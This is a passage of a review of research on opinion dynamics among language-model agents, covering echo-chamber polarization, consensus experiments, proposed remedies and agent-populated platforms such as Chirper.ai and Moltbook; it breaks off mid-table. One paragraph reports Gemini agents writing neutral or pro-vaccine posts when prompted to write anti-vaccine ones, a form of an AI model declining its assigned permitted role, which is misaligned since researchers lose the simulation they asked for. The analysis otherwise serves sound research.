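An older paper, *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024), used topics outside party politics. Groups of 100 agents discussed whether AI should have human rights, and whether students with a master's degree should take a doctorate or find a job. Stances were on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, and 20 agents started at each point. In each of ten turns, every agent read the stances and reasons of five others and then stated its own again.

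The agents did not choose their partners. For an agent with a positive stance s_i, the program gave another agent with stance s_j the weight

1 / (1 + exp(−α(s_j − s_i)))

and it used the mirror image of this formula for negative stances. A larger α makes the group more closed. Consider an agent at +1 on the first turn, and assume that the program draws partners in proportion to these weights. With α = 1, about 44% of its partners come from +2, 30% from +1, 16% from neutral and only 10% from the other side. With α = 0.5, the corresponding figures are 32%, 26%, 19% and 23%.

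In a closed group, an agent hears mostly from its own side, especially from members more extreme than itself. Any agent that is influenced by what it hears would become more extreme under this rule. Even the "open" groups somewhat favour an agent's own side, although Ohagi found similar results with α at or near zero.

The table shows the average number of agents at each stance after ten turns, over three runs per setting.

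| Model and language | AI rights, open | AI rights, closed | Doctorate or job, open | Doctorate or job, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | All "better not" | 69 "better not", 31 "better to" | Nearly all or all for a doctorate | 87 for a doctorate, 11 for a job |
| GPT-4, English | 99 "must not" | 55 "must not", 45 "must" | 54 for a job, 42 for a doctorate | 45 for a job, 44 for a doctorate |
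| GPT-3.5, Japanese | All "better not" | All "better not" | All neutral | All neutral |
| GPT-4, Japanese | 77 "must not", 21 in favour | 57 "must not", 43 "must" | All neutral | All neutral |

On AI rights, GPT-4 behaved as Ohagi expected, with closed groups splitting almost evenly between the two extremes and open groups mostly or almost entirely opposing such rights. On doctorates, language mattered more than whether a group was closed or open. GPT-4 agents divided in English even in open groups, but in Japanese they all ended up neutral, even in closed ones. Ohagi suggests that the models absorbed cultural differences from their training text, since fewer people take doctorates in Japan than in the United States.

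Ohagi also fitted a straight line that predicts an agent's new stance on AI rights from its old one and the average stance it has just heard. For GPT-4 in English, the weights are 0.72 on the old stance and 0.53 on the others', which add up to 1.25. In a plain averaging model, the weights would add up to 1, and an agent that heard only its own opinion would keep it. If Ohagi's line has no constant term and the fit holds at +1, an agent at +1 that hears an average of +1 would on average move to +1.25, so agreement alone would make opinions more extreme.

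GPT-3.5 in Japanese gave a weight of 0.08 to its earlier answer and 0.90 to the stances it heard, so its agents largely adopted those stances. It was the only combination of model and language in which every group, closed or open, became unanimous. A closed group can therefore divide or unite, depending on how much weight the model gives to its earlier answer.

### Following and unfollowing

Agents can sort into camps without changing their opinions. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simple platform on which 500 agents post, repost and follow one another. The agents run on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each has a persona based on a respondent to a survey of American voters, with a fixed party preference, ideology, age, income and religion. A language model expanded these personas into biographies with jobs and hobbies.

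Over 10,000 steps, the program picks agents at random and shows them news headlines and a feed. Half of the feed's ten posts come from accounts the agent follows, and the other half are popular posts from accounts it doesn't. The follower network became strongly partisan. The average E-I index over five runs was −0.84, so about 92% of the ties it counts were within a party. Piao and colleagues count 35% of respondents in the same survey as leaning left and 32% as leaning right, so unequal camps can't explain such a low value.

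Attention was even more concentrated, with a tenth of the posts receiving 90% of the reposts. More partisan agents also had slightly more followers, although the correlation averaged only 0.11 and was 0.01 in one run.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that partisan networks can arise without any recommendation algorithm. Their basic feed does use one, since it promotes popular posts. But the network remained just as partisan when they replaced these with the newest posts, so their conclusion about partisan ties still holds.

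People might not sort as strongly as these agents do. Piao and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which language models generated realistic social networks but overestimated political homophily. An agent prompted to be a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real voter would. Larooij and Törnberg obtained the same general pattern with a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1, but they too gave their agents personas with a party preference. They describe their findings as a starting point and warn that the models carry biases that are hard to inspect.

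In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the model to determine both the agents' opinions and their ties. At each step, one agent reads a limited feed and writes a post that reflects its updated opinion. With probability p, it then reviews its contacts, drops at most one and picks a replacement from five candidates. The published prompts include an instruction to write a post that the user would realistically write, but none to persuade anyone.

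In a first simulation about COVID-19 vaccines, most agents started close to neutral. Agents running on ChatGPT split into opposing clusters, while agents running on Google's Gemini moved towards agreement in favour of vaccination. Discussion may have contributed little to this agreement, because Gemini often wrote neutral or supportive posts even when prompted to write anti-vaccine ones. As a result, some of the agents that were supposed to oppose vaccines never argued against them.

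Gu and colleagues started their main simulations from real posts and networks of about 1,000 users each, drawn from discussions of COVID-19 vaccines, the war in Ukraine or the 2024 American election. After 2,000 steps, they compared the simulated networks with the real ones. On the vaccine data, the average error in modularity was between 0.026 and 0.029 for the five language models, compared with 0.064 for an older model based on equations. The older model did better on some measures for the election network, including how strongly similar users were connected.

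The simulations reproduced who ends up connected to whom fairly well, but they reproduced changes of opinion poorly. Among users who did change their stance, the language models predicted the new stance correctly in 34% to 46% of cases, compared with 33% for random updating. Gu and colleagues call this stance accuracy. It measures whether predictions match what users later posted, so a prediction that someone will adopt a false belief counts as accurate if they do.

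The choice of model also affects which ties form. When Gu and colleagues gave different models identical prompts, any two of them agreed on both whom to drop and whom to follow only about 30% of the time. They agreed more often on whom to drop.

In a further test, the researchers added a fictional news story to the feeds. A positive story about vaccines raised average support, but so did an alarming one about deaths and severe reactions. The researchers suggest that the pro-vaccine majority responded to the alarming story by posting more supportive messages. A model's tendency to avoid writing against vaccines, which they had seen with Gemini, could produce the same result.

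### Attempts to reduce the division

Piao and colleagues tested five remedies on a population that had already divided over the parties. They introduced each remedy at round 35 and compared the results up to round 40 with those of a population that received no remedy. Their "level of polarisation" measures extremity as the average distance from neutral, counting moderate positions as 1 and outer ones as 2.

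| Remedy | Effect on extremity |
|---|---|
| Tell agents to be open-minded about messages | Down 11.8% |
| Add an influencer who sends everyone neutral messages | Down 8.8% |
| Deliver messages only from moderate opponents | Down about 2% |
| Assign random partners | Smaller reduction than the top two, only in the right camp |
| Tell agents to seek out diverse partners | Limited reduction, ties hardly changed |

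Piao and colleagues conclude that encouraging openness works better than rewiring an established network. But their most effective remedy is an instruction in the same prompt that asks for the agent's opinion, so agents may give more moderate answers because they were told to be open-minded, whatever the messages contain. Even with that instruction, the effect was modest. If the average distance from neutral were 1.5, for example, a fall of 11.8% would equal about one agent in six moving one step towards neutral.

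The neutral influencer can send every agent up to two messages per round. An agent that also receives one message from each of four ordinary contacts would get up to a third of its messages from the influencer. Few accounts on a real platform have that much reach.

The instruction to seek out diverse partners came too late, because by round 35 the network had almost stopped changing and agents kept the like-minded contacts they already had. The paper's supplement lists this remedy among the two most effective in one place and calls it the least effective in another. The second ranking fits this explanation better.

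A separate test on abortion combined encouragement to be open-minded with messages from opponents. Agents read about a made-up study that linked open-mindedness to success in life. Among agents that heard only from their own side, this reduced extremity by about 1%, which was not statistically significant. Extremity fell significantly when agents read about the study and heard only from opponents, and it fell by more than when they heard from opponents without reading about the study.

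Larooij and Törnberg tried six changes to their platform, and deliberately made them more drastic than a commercial company would accept.

| Change to the platform | Result |
|---|---|
| Show the newest posts instead of popular ones | Attention more equal, partisan ties unchanged, extreme users relatively more prominent |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention somewhat more equal, partisan ties unchanged |
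| Favour posts from the other party | Little effect on anything |
| Favour posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | More ties across parties, but attention slightly less equal |
| Hide follower and repost counts | More following and reposting, partisan ties largely unchanged |
| Hide biographies when agents decide whom to follow | Little effect on partisan ties |

Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts had the largest effect on partisan ties. The average E-I index moved from −0.84 to −0.74, so cross-party ties rose from about 8% to 13% of all ties. But one of the five runs on the unmodified platform also produced −0.74, and with so few runs the size of the improvement is uncertain. Changes to the feed could only affect whom an agent followed, not how partisan it was, because party preferences are part of the personas.

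Gu and colleagues found that more frequent rewiring made the vaccine network less segregated, whereas in Piao and colleagues' experiment, agents formed camps because they could change partners. The starting points probably explain the difference. Gu and colleagues began with a real network that was already divided and offered random replacements, so each change could bring in an agent from outside the cluster. Piao and colleagues began with a mixed network, where dropping a partner it disagreed with made an agent's contacts more alike.

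Final modularity also depended on which users the platform suggested. It was 0.745 when the platform suggested users with the most similar posts, 0.711 with friends of friends, 0.689 with random users and 0.679 with users from the most distant part of the network.

Gu and colleagues also report that distant suggestions reduced "stance polarisation" and friend-of-friend suggestions increased it. They define stance polarisation as the difference between the shares of posts for and against vaccines, so a population divided 50 to 50 scores 0 and one divided 90 to 10 scores 0.8. A fall in this score could therefore mean that the two sides have become more equal in number, and is not evidence that their views have moved closer together.

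None of these simulations tested its remedies on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) shows one way to compare agents with people. It ran 13,835 agents on a simulated platform and found that adding news posts to their feeds had effects in the same direction as in a similar experiment on people. But the outcome was engagement with verified news, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents and people would respond alike to a remedy for political division.

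## Experiments in which agents converge, and what decides the outcome

Agents tend to form camps when they choose their own contacts or when a persona ties them to one side. Otherwise they often end up agreeing, even on questions where one answer is as good as another.

### Following a visible majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had agents choose between two meaningless options, the letters k and z. The paper, since published in *Science Advances*, covers ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Half the agents started with each letter. At each step, the program picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the others, under random names, with their current choices. The agent had to reply with the opinion it supported. The prompt called the others "friends" but didn't mention the majority or any reward for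 agreeing.

The agents have no memory, and the list in each agent's prompt leaves out its own current choice, so an agent can't hold on to an opinion. This design tests conformity cleanly, but it also rules out lasting camps like those Piao and colleagues observed.

The names of the options affect which one the models choose. When De Marzo and colleagues called them "yes" and "no", the models were strongly biased towards "yes". The researchers therefore used letters instead, and swapped the two at random to cancel any remaining bias.

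The state of the group is its average opinion m, the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. In groups of 50, nine of the ten models closely followed one formula for the probability that an agent picks the first option:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to +1, so an agent becomes more likely to pick an option as more of the others hold it. The only parameter is β, the majority force, which measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the others hold the first option, so m = 0.2. The agent then picks that option with probability 50% if β is 0, 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3.

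At β = 1, an agent picks the majority option about as often as the others already hold it, so a majority does not tend to grow. Above 1, a small majority grows until the agents' random choices balance the pull of the majority. At β = 1.5, it stops growing when about 93% of agents hold the majority option. Physicists use the same equations for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to align with the average of the rest.

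Complete agreement requires a stronger force. Even in a unanimous group, an agent picks the other option with probability 1/(1 + exp(2β)), which is 1.8% at β = 2. In a group of 50, about one agent dissents per round of updates, so the group is often unanimous. In a group of 1,000, about 18 dissent, and the group is almost never unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues put the required force at about half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

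For most models the majority force also weakens as the group grows. Groups stop reaching agreement at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that didn't fit the formula, tended to go against small majorities and never reached agreement in groups of 50. Piao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents also divided into camps, so weak conformity alone can't explain the camps among their GPT-3.5 agents.

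A group above its limit doesn't divide into camps either, because its agents keep switching. In one demonstration, 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B ended up in many small groups because the program split any group that hadn't agreed after about ten updates per agent, sorting the agents by the option each held at that moment.

The limits rise with the models' scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues compare this with the way primate species with a relatively larger neocortex live in larger groups. A simpler explanation is that a small majority is hard to spot in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, which weakens this explanation. However, a model that can count on request may not do so unprompted. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show only that "a basic ingredient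 is in place" for cooperation. The newest model in the study dates from June 2024, so the limits themselves are probably out of date.

### When larger groups become more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that larger groups settle on the same answer more reliably. The agents play a naming game in which two agents, paired at random, each pick one of two words without seeing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt contains its last five encounters and nothing about the rest of the population.

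When agents choose between two words and remember up to five encounters, only 1,365 memories are possible. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations. The simulations closely matched direct runs with the models. The simulations covered GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his".

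Agents earn points for matching, so it isn't surprising that the populations agree. Which word they agree on is more interesting. Flint and colleagues compare a model's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word that a population of 24 agents settles on. For "American" and "Mexican", interaction strengthened a preference that agents already had. For "White" and "African", agents had no clear preference at first, but the populations settled on "African" more often. For "straight" and "gay", the populations tended to settle on the word that agents had at first favoured less.

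This last effect can arise because a model's first choice shows only how it behaves with an empty memory, and every memory is full after five encounters. For example, a model might pick word A 60% of the time at the start but favour B whenever its memory contains an equal mix of both. A population of such agents would start with more A and could still end with B.

Populations of different models can also converge on different outcomes even when the models' first choices are similar. Flint and colleagues found nearly identical individual tendencies in the choice between "her" and "his", yet the Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" and the GPT and Llama populations on "his".

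The outcome depends less on chance in larger groups. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of the runs that reached agreement with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A few lucky matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but as the group grows, the luck averages out and the model's typical response to its memories decides the outcome. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only with six or more agents, so a test on a pair would have missed it.

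De Marzo's larger groups failed to agree, while Flint's agreed more predictably, probably because of what the agents see. In De Marzo's experiment, the list each agent sees grows with the group, and the model follows the majority less strongly when the list is long. In the naming game, an agent sees five encounters whether the population has ten members or ten thousand.

Large Llama populations, however, never settled on one word when the choice was between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For the second pair, Flint and colleagues calculated that unanimous agreement on either word is unstable, meaning that stray uses of the other word spread instead of dying out.

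### Agents that accept too readily

Agents can also converge because they give in to arguments. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, had 140 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship once its crew has replaced every part. In earlier work by Chuang and colleagues, agents had drifted towards the scientific answer, so Cau and colleagues picked a question that has none.

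Each agent has an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The program pairs agents at random. One argues for its opinion, and the other accepts, rejects or ignores the argument. Accepting moves the listener's opinion one step towards the speaker's, and rejecting moves it one step away. The agents ran on two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

In almost every setting, the population came to agree with the statement under discussion. Agents concluded that the ship is the same when they debated whether it "is the same", and that it isn't when they debated whether it "is not the same". Because the wording led populations running on the same model to opposite conclusions, their consensus is no evidence for either answer.

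Whatever their own opinion, Mistral agents accepted an argument more often the more strongly the speaker agreed with the statement. This alone pushes opinions towards agreement. Llama agents accepted nearly every argument, including many from speakers who strongly disagreed. Accepting arguments equally from all speakers would draw opinions towards the middle of the scale, so the Llama agents must also have been somewhat readier to move towards agreement than away from it.

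Cau and colleagues found fallacies of relevance, in which the premises don't support the conclusion, in nearly half of the speakers' statements in most settings. They also found appeals to emotion and credibility. They conclude that fallacious arguments strongly influence the agents. But an agent that accepts nearly every argument will accept fallacious ones too, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the fallacies persuaded it. Payandeh and colleagues, whom they cite, provide stronger evidence because they compared flawed arguments with sound ones. GPT-4 agreed with the flawed arguments 67% of the time, significantly more often than with the sound ones.

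The speakers also repeated themselves. In populations that started at the two extremes, only 21% to 23% of the sentences from Mistral speakers were unique, so most of these exchanges can't have given the listener anything new.

A similar effect can occur in a naming game in which the listener answers yes or no. Under the classical rules, a listener adds a word to its list if the word isn't already there. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) adds a case those rules exclude, in which a language model says yes to a word that was never on its list and discards all the words that were.

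### Contact between the two sides

In these debates, any agent could meet any other. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) repeated the debate about the ship with 100 agents on fixed networks. One group started at "strongly agree" and the other at "strongly disagree". A parameter h controlled homophily as the network grew. At h = 0, new agents formed ties only with the other group, at 0.5 they ignored group membership, and at 1 they formed ties only within their own group.

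With equal groups, agents running on Llama 3.2 3B moved quickly towards agreement when h was 0.25 or less. They moved more slowly at 0.5 and 0.75, and at 1 several opinions remained after 100 rounds. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, stayed close to the initial 50-50 split at every level of homophily.

Gemma agents may have been rejecting whatever they heard. Every agent starts at one end of the scale, where rejecting an opposing argument can't push it any further, so if all the agents rejected every opposing argument, their opinions would appear not to change.

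The published rules leave opinions unchanged when two agents with the same opinion meet, and all members of a group start with the same opinion. Opinions still changed in the Llama runs at h = 1, so some ties between the groups must have remained, perhaps among the few agents from which the network grew. These runs therefore show the effect of very little contact between the groups rather than none.

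Cau and colleagues then told each listener how opinions were distributed among its contacts. Gemma agents now changed their opinions, mostly in the direction their contacts favoured. With equal groups and low homophily, they shifted towards agreement. At h = 1, the initial split again barely changed.

The results for unequal groups show why the majority among an agent's contacts needs to be distinguished from the majority in the population. Suppose 90 agents strongly disagree and 10 strongly agree. At homophily h = 0, the 90 are connected almost entirely to the 10, so each of the 90 hears mostly agreement even though most of the population disagrees. This was the only level of homophily at which Gemma's minority grew substantially. Llama's minority grew at every level up to 0.75. At that level, many of the majority's contacts must also have disagreed, so Llama agents probably also had the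 general readiness to agree seen in the earlier debates.

These experiments used one question, two small models and one network per level of homophily. The ten runs per condition show how much the debates vary on a given network, but another network with the same homophily might give different results.

A population can reach agreement even when each agent has few contacts. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the recorded probabilities from the naming game to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In the sparsest networks, each agent had four randomly chosen contacts. Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached agreement in every run on every network.

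Sparse networks made agreement slower for three of the four models. With four contacts per agent, QwQ-32B populations took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as when everyone could meet everyone. With 16 contacts, they took at most 1.8 times as long. Fixed neighbours can agree among themselves on a word that the rest of the population is abandoning, and undoing these local agreements takes time. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all contacts before every encounter, the ten slowest combinations reached agreement 45% sooner.

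A sparse network could help Llama agents converge. Populations never settled on "old" or "young" when every agent could meet every other, but they always did when each agent had four fixed contacts. Reshuffling the contacts eliminated this effect.

The network connecting the agents can also change which word they converge on. With the same model, words and probabilities, 100,000 GPT-4o agents converged on "she" in every run when any agent could meet any other, and on "he" in every run when each agent had four contacts.

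A committed minority can sometimes overturn agreement among agents. Passaro and colleagues started with populations of 10,000 agents that all used the same word, then replaced some with agents that always used the other word. In the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the median share needed to overturn the agreement in at least half the runs was about 3% if the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest. Results varied widely around these medians. Between 1 and 32 committed agents were enough for some Llama populations, while in seven conditions the other word won only when every agent was committed to it.

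Memory also affects the outcome. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied memory length across eight networks of 16 agents. Passaro and colleagues cite this work as evidence that consensus depends on how much the agents remember. Their own simulations fix memory at five encounters.

### How much comes from the persona and how much from the model

Most of these experiments run every agent on the same model, so they can't show how different models affect each other. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) mixed two, three or four models on one simulated platform. It took the personas from accounts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and rotated them among the models, so the same persona ran on different models in different runs. The prompts never revealed which model ran an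 agent.

The language model behind an agent explained more of the variation in how many comments the agent's posts received than its persona did. The share explained by the model was larger when the mix included more models.

| Models on the platform | Variation explained by the model | Variation explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

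Agents running on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, received the most comments in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included it. The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when it ran on Magistral-Small, a Mistral model.

The growth in the model's share may partly reflect which models took part. Every run with four models included both gpt-oss-20b and Magistral-Small, the most and least popular of the five, whereas most runs with two models did not. The outcome also measures attention rather than opinion. Agents of every model favoured posts by gpt-oss-20b, which would concentrate attention on them without necessarily dividing the population, but if those posts leaned towards one view, that view would reach more agents.

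A persona can still determine what an agent says it believes, perhaps too completely. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) compared language models with 1,571 people who had answered surveys about health, climate change or pandemic politics. The models received a profile of each person's demographics, attitudes, behaviour and personal contacts. They then rated how accurate false claims were, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing they would be to share them.

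The profile explained between 58% and 87% of the variation in the simulated respondents' answers, compared with 4% to 23% among people. The models' answers depended heavily on attitudes such as trust in science, and removing the information about personal contacts barely affected how well the profile predicted them. For people, both kinds of information mattered. Belief and sharing were also more closely correlated among the simulated respondents (0.74 to 0.96) than among people (0.34 to 0.61).

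Each simulated respondent answered alone, so this is only indirect evidence about populations. But if a stated attitude determines a model's answer more tightly than a person's, agents with political personas should be harder to persuade than the voters they represent, and camps in such simulations should be more stable than human ones. The neglect of personal contacts doesn't contradict the Gemma result, because the Gemma agents received their contacts' opinions on the question itself, whereas the survey profiles described respondents' social networks more generally.

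### What separates agreement from division

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change one condition and keep the rest the same. In Piao and colleagues' experiment, one camp came to dominate when agents could not choose their partners. In the debates about the ship, Llama agents moved towards agreement when the two groups had plenty of contact, and more slowly or less completely when they had little. Passaro's agents agreed even with as few as four contacts, because their contacts did not depend on which word they used. Division therefore seems to depend more on whether agents' ties follow their opinions than on how many ties they have.

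An agent also needs some reason to keep its opinion. De Marzo's agents couldn't see their own previous choice, while Piao's saw theirs in every prompt, and Larooij and Törnberg's had a fixed party preference. No experiment here varies this condition alone, but it would explain why GPT-4o agents can form two camps in one experiment and follow the majority in another.

Showing agents the majority's view can sway a model that ignores single arguments, as it did with Gemma. But it promotes agreement across the whole population only if most agents see the same majority, and agents in a segregated cluster see the cluster's own. De Marzo's formula may not carry over to networks for the same reason. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) reproduces De Marzo's experiment and seven other simulations with statistical stand-ins that need little compute, and argues that one average agent can represent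 a population when all agents react to the same population-wide signal. When agents react to their neighbours or their own community, the error in this approximation doesn't necessarily shrink as the population grows.

The question agents discuss affects the outcome because models already have preferences about it. Piao's agents divided over gun control but soon agreed about the shape of the Earth. Rewarding agents for matching, as in the naming game, also pushes them towards agreement. The same conditions can give opposite results on different models, as they did with Llama and Gemma.

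Most rows in the table differ in several conditions, so a comparison between two studies can't isolate a cause. None of the outcomes measures accuracy.

| Study | Who chooses partners | Starting opinions | Can agents see the majority? | Question | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piao and colleagues, main runs | The agents | Assigned, 40% neutral | Only among contacts | American politics | GPT-3.5 | Two camps |
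| Piao and colleagues, random or fixed partners | The program | Assigned, 40% neutral | Only among contacts | American politics | GPT-3.5 | One camp of about 75% |
| Larooij and Törnberg | The agents | Fixed party preference | No, only a feed | News and politics | GPT-4o mini | Partisan clusters |
| Ohagi, closed groups | The program, favouring an agent's own side | Assigned evenly | Five agents' stances | Rights for AI | GPT-4, in English | Split of 55 to 45 at the extremes |
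| Ohagi, open groups | The program, with a weaker preference | Assigned evenly | Five agents' stances | Rights for AI | GPT-4, in English | 99 of 100 opposed |
| McGuinness and colleagues, few neighbours | The program, from the most similar agents | None, but different memories | No | Prettiest flower | LLaMA-2-7B | Several stable silos |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Nobody, all see all | Half for each option, not remembered | Yes | Meaningless labels | Ten models | Agreement up to a size that depends on the model |
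| Flint and colleagues | The program, at random | None | No, only five encounters | Choice of word, with a reward for matching | Four models | Agreement, with two exceptions in large Llama populations |
| Passaro and colleagues | The program, from fixed contacts | None | No, only five encounters | Choice of word, with a reward for matching | The same four models | Agreement in most cases, usually slower |
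| Cau and colleagues, 2025 | The program, at random | Assigned | No | Ship of Theseus | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Agreement with the statement under discussion |
| Cau and colleagues, 2026, contacts' opinions hidden | The program, from fixed contacts | Assigned extremes | No | Ship of Theseus | Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B | Llama moves towards agreement if groups mix, Gemma stays split |
| Cau and colleagues, 2026, contacts' opinions shown | The program, from fixed contacts | Assigned extremes | Only among contacts | Ship of Theseus | Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B | Both move towards agreement if groups mix, and the split largely persists if they don't |

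## What has been observed on social platforms populated by agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the prompts, chose the question and decided when to stop. On the public platforms Chirper.ai and Moltbook, agents post for each other without an experimenter in charge. Studies of the two platforms seem to disagree. On Chirper.ai, agents followed others that posted similar things, and connected agents grew more alike over a year. On Moltbook, agents that commented on a post didn't move towards it afterwards.

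### Who sets up the agents

Chirper.ai resembles X. Most of its agents start with a persona, which the platform calls a backstory. The program repeatedly prompts each agent to choose an action, such as posting, replying, following, unfollowing, searching the web or looking at trending posts. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) reports that every prompt includes the backstory, that agents have a memory of their past posts and actions, and that no human interferes once an agent has started. The study's data cover 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. Of these agents, 4,805 had no backstory.

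Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 and resembles Reddit, with topical communities called submolts. Its agents are often personal assistants or coding agents that take part alongside their other work, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Most run on OpenClaw, a program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. A file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and a "heartbeat" wakes the agent at intervals to browse the site and decide whether to post. Meta has since acquired the platform, according to a March 2026 Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

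An owner's instructions can determine how an agent reacts to others. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes rules telling a cautious Moltbook agent to avoid strong opinions and to disengage if another agent challenges it. An agent that follows these rules would show little sign of influence, whatever it read.

People can also write or prompt individual posts. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could use the exposed system to post as any agent.

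Ning Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. For each of 9,838 authors with at least five posts, he divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. He classed authors with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

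These figures are less certain than they look. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random half the time would score 0.71 and count as ambiguous even if no person ever intervened. A 44-hour shutdown in early February can also inflate scores. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after, scores about 1.5 if the calculation includes the gap.

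The gap that the shutdown left in posting records could also affect Ning Li's main check on the method. Owners had to log their agents in again after the shutdown, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, well above the overall share. He concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But the gap itself could make any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown look irregular. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the owner's Twitter profile, showed no association with timing.

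### Choosing similar contacts and becoming similar

Agents that follow each other may post similar things because they chose contacts who were already like them, or because they influenced each other afterwards. Either would produce the same pattern in a single snapshot of the network.

Hashemi and Macy began with such a snapshot. As in the flower experiment, software turned each post into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, and they averaged the lists for each agent. An algorithm then divided the network into communities based only on who followed whom, and they dropped communities with less than 1% of the agents. They compared each agent with the members of its own community and with 100 random agents outside it. On average, agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community as to outsiders.

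To separate the two explanations, they looked at how similar agents were when one followed another. The main text reports that agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents, but the appendix shows that 1.91 is a ratio of similarities, not probabilities. For example, if an agent's average similarity to agents it didn't follow were 0.20, its average similarity to those it did follow would be about 0.38.

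This is good evidence that agents chose similar contacts only if the comparison excludes posts made after the follow. The published definition averages an agent's posts without giving a cut-off date, and if later posts are included, any influence after the follow would raise the ratio too. Agents also find each other by searching for words and browsing trending topics, so an agent that posts about cats is more likely to come across others that do. Agents may therefore follow similar agents without preferring them to others they have seen.

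To study influence, Hashemi and Macy measured how similar connected agents were after different lengths of time. Similarity rose about sixfold in a year, whether or not the agents had backstories. Agents' posts also became less similar to their own backstories. Since the similarity measure can't exceed 1, a sixfold rise means connected agents started at about 0.17 or less.

Influence is a plausible explanation, but there are others. Agents can unfollow each other, so the connections that last a year may be between agents that were already becoming more alike. All agents on the platform might also have drifted towards the same style. Their posts became easier for a detector to recognise as machine-written over time, which fits such a drift. Comparing agents with and without backstories doesn't rule this out, but comparing connected pairs with unconnected pairs over the same period would help.

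Information about an agent's contacts also slightly improved predictions of its opinions. A smaller language model given only an agent's backstory predicted whether the agent was favourable or hostile to humans with an F1 score of 80.1 out of 100, where guessing would score about 50. Adding the contacts' posts and opinions raised this to 83.3. For liberal or conservative leaning, the score rose from 64.2 to 69.2. The improvement could come from contacts influencing an agent's opinions or from agents choosing like-minded contacts.

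*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) found communities among 33,299 Chirper.ai agents. Agents grouped by language, and those that mostly used English also grouped by similar content. Hashemi and Macy object that this earlier study built its network from likes, dislikes and comments, which favours finding homophily because agents tend to react to content that interests them. Their own network uses follows, which avoids part of this problem.

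### Liberal and conservative agents

Hashemi and Macy also tested whether agents tended to follow others who shared their politics. They selected posts containing at least one of 253 political terms. Three copies of GPT-4o mini, prompted to judge as a liberal, a conservative and a moderate, classified each post's leaning by vote. The network analysis included only the 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative agents that had at least five political posts and a clear leaning. Because this selection leaves out agents in the middle, the results describe who followed whom but don't measure how divided the whole population was.

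| Measure | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
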